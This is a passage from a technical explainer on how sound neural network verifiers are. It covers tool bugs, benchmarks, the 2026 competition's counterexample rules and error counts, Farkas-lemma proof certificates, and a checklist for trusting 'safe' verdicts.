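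| Verifier | Networks with average pooling (20 problems) | Networks with tanh (18 problems) | Vision transformers (20 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 0 | 10 | 19 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 0 | not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | 0 | not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same problems because both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each small window of values with its average, then moves the window along. The library assumed that the window always moved by its own width, and it silently computed wrong bounds when it did not. Its developers have fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, although its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi's quadratic programming engine.

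None of the verifiers gave a false "safe" verdict on the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ones without pooling. That is reassuring for the networks PEREGRiNN was designed for, but the test covered only 106 problems from convolutional networks and 31 from fully connected ones.

In SAT ReLU, a benchmark that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester proposed, the correct answers come from logic instead of training. It contains 50 formulas that have a solution and 50 that do not, each translated into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, much as in the proof that verification is NP-complete. One output reaches 1 only if the formula holds. The other is positive whenever an input is not exactly 0 or 1, and a violation requires it to be at most 0. An input of 0.9999999 therefore doesn't count as a 1, so the benchmark also tests numerical precision. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck,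 NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 problems correctly.

SAT ReLU includes both safe and unsafe problems whose answers are known for certain, but its networks are unlike trained ones. SoundnessBench uses trained networks, though a verifier can avoid the test by finding the hidden violation. Kaulen and colleagues point out that every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition was unsafe, so any verifier that claimed one was safe had a bug. The 2026 version has 60 problems, and tools proved 14 safe. α,β-CROWN found violations in 45 others, so those violations were no longer well hidden from the best tool.

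Developers can also test a verifier without knowing whether the property is true. ACT compares the bounds it computes for the network with values from real runs. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 1 on the first neuron's pre-activation in the running example, running the network at (1, 1) would give a pre-activation of 2 and expose the error.

### Replaying a counterexample

When a checker runs a reported violation through the network, the result can depend on how far it lets inputs exceed their limits. Suppose the property is that f never reaches 1.00005, which is true because the maximum of f is 1.0. If the checker lets inputs exceed their limits by 0.0001, a tool can submit x2 = 1.0001 and get f = 1.0001. The checker would then accept both "safe" and "unsafe" as correct.

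Earlier competitions had this problem. Ladner and colleagues changed the rule in 2026, so that a counterexample must now satisfy the original input constraints exactly. The organisers run it through one fixed version of the software ONNX Runtime on a CPU and ignore any output values that the tool supplies. There are three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct. It also proves that any tool reporting "safe" was wrong.
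- If the output misses the unsafe set by no more than 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result cannot be used to penalise other tools.
- Otherwise the organisers count the verdict as incorrect.

In the example, the input (1, 1) gives f = 1.0, which misses the threshold by 0.00005. This puts it in the intermediate class, so a tool that correctly reports "safe" is not penalized. The rule cannot settle every case near the boundary, because the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic and another program might round differently.

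This check works in only one direction. The competition normally detects a false "safe" verdict only when another tool finds a valid violation.

### What the 2026 error counts mean

The competition's count of errors combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not measure unsoundness directly.

| Tool | Errors | Benchmarks on which they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on text classifiers, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
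| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 on three other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on image distortions, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate, an early project by David Shriver, has by far the most errors, but their cause is fairly harmless. A last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. The text classifiers have 662 unsafe problems, so Agate may have found violations in almost all of them and received no credit. The bug has since been fixed.

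Ladner and colleagues do not explain the errors of NeuralSAT or nnenum. The errors are concentrated on the text classifiers, which suggests that each tool's errors share a cause, but that cause could be either false proofs or badly recorded counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's single error was on a problem that no other tool settled. Since no other result could have contradicted a "safe" verdict there, the error was most likely a counterexample that failed the check.

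A low error count does not show that a tool's proofs are sound. SobolBox samples the network, searches for its extreme outputs and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer states that these verdicts are not sound, but the competition credited it with 204 correct "safe" verdicts, including 115 on ACAS Xu, and recorded only two errors.

### Certificates that a separate program can check

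A verifier can avoid asking for trust by producing a proof. For a linear program, the proof is a list of multipliers like the one that ruled out f ≥ 2.1 in the running example. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible program has such a list: a set of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y ≥ 0 such that

yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The first condition makes every variable cancel, and the second makes the remaining statement about constants false. A certificate therefore needs at most one number per constraint, and checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

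In the running example, the relaxation alone cannot prove that f stays below 1.3, so the proof needs a tree. The tree splits on the first neuron and gives one list of multipliers for each case.

| Inequality | Multiplier, neuron 1 active | Multiplier, neuron 1 inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 ≤ h1 + 0.1 h2 − x1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 ≤ x1 + x2 (active) or h1 ≤ 0 (inactive) | 1 | 1 |
| h2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
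| x1 ≤ 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| x2 ≤ 1 | 0.95 | 0 |
| −1 ≤ x1 | 0 | 0.95 |
| −1 ≤ x2 | 0 | 0.05 |

In both cases the variables cancel and leave 1.3 ≤ 1.1. The checker then confirms that the cases cover both phases of the neuron. It must also check the bounds −2 and 2 used in the inequality for h2. In a larger tree, each bound the verifier has tightened needs its own justification.

The multipliers do not have to be exact. Suppose the solver returns 0.94 instead of 0.95 for x2 ≤ 1. The sum in the active case is then 1.3 ≤ 1.09 + 0.01 x2. Since x2 ≤ 1, the right side is at most 1.1, so the contradiction still holds. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, a poor multiplier may cause it to reject a valid proof but never to accept a false one. The checker would also catch the solver's error in the rescaled network above, because it would keep the coefficient 10⁻¹⁰ and the variables would not cancel.

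The main difficulty is the number of leaves. Storing 1,000 multipliers for each of a million leaves would take 8 gigabytes in double precision. A verifier can save space by storing only the tree of phases, but then the checker has to solve every leaf itself.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added certificates based on Farkas' lemma to Marabou. On ACAS Xu, producing the certificates succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time. But Zhou and colleagues observe that such a system is specific to one verifier, so it cannot check the verdicts of most other tools.

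Later work has tried to cover more verifiers. Some verifiers simplify a network before they analyse it, and a proof about the simpler network applies to the original only if the simplification is also justified. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, which they present as preliminary work, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) proposed proving both the simplification and the result for the simpler network. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer use the tree of phases as a common proof format that different verifiers can produce.

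The 2026 competition did not require proofs for "safe" verdicts, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. Even a checked certificate normally applies to the network in exact arithmetic, so it does not solve the deployment problem that Szász and colleagues identified.

### A checklist for a "safe" verdict

1. **Read the label correctly.** In competition files "unsat" means safe, but PEREGRiNN's appendix uses the labels the other way round.
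2. **Ask what kind of claim it is.** SobolBox's "safe" verdicts rest on sampling, and NNV has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees.
3. **Compare the verified file with the deployed network.** The weights, their precision and any processing of the input should match.
4. **Test the property on a case that should fail.** In the running example, lowering the threshold from 1.3 to 0.9 should produce "unsafe" and a valid input. If it doesn't, the property may be written incorrectly.
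5. **Ask for a margin.** The example still passes with a threshold of 1.2, so ordinary rounding errors are unlikely to matter. A proof that only just succeeds deserves more suspicion.
6. **Look at the weights if the network comes from an untrusted source.** Very large and very small weights in the same network can cause numerical errors, whether or not someone put them there deliberately. Their absence does not rule out an attack.
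7. **Attack the deployed program itself.** A failed attack proves nothing, but a successful one overrides the verdict.
8. **Run a second verifier that uses different code.** Agreement between α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT is weaker evidence than it appears, because both use auto_LiRPA.
9. **Request a certificate and check it with a separate program.** If the verifier cannot produce one, record its version, settings and hardware so that someone else can repeat the run.
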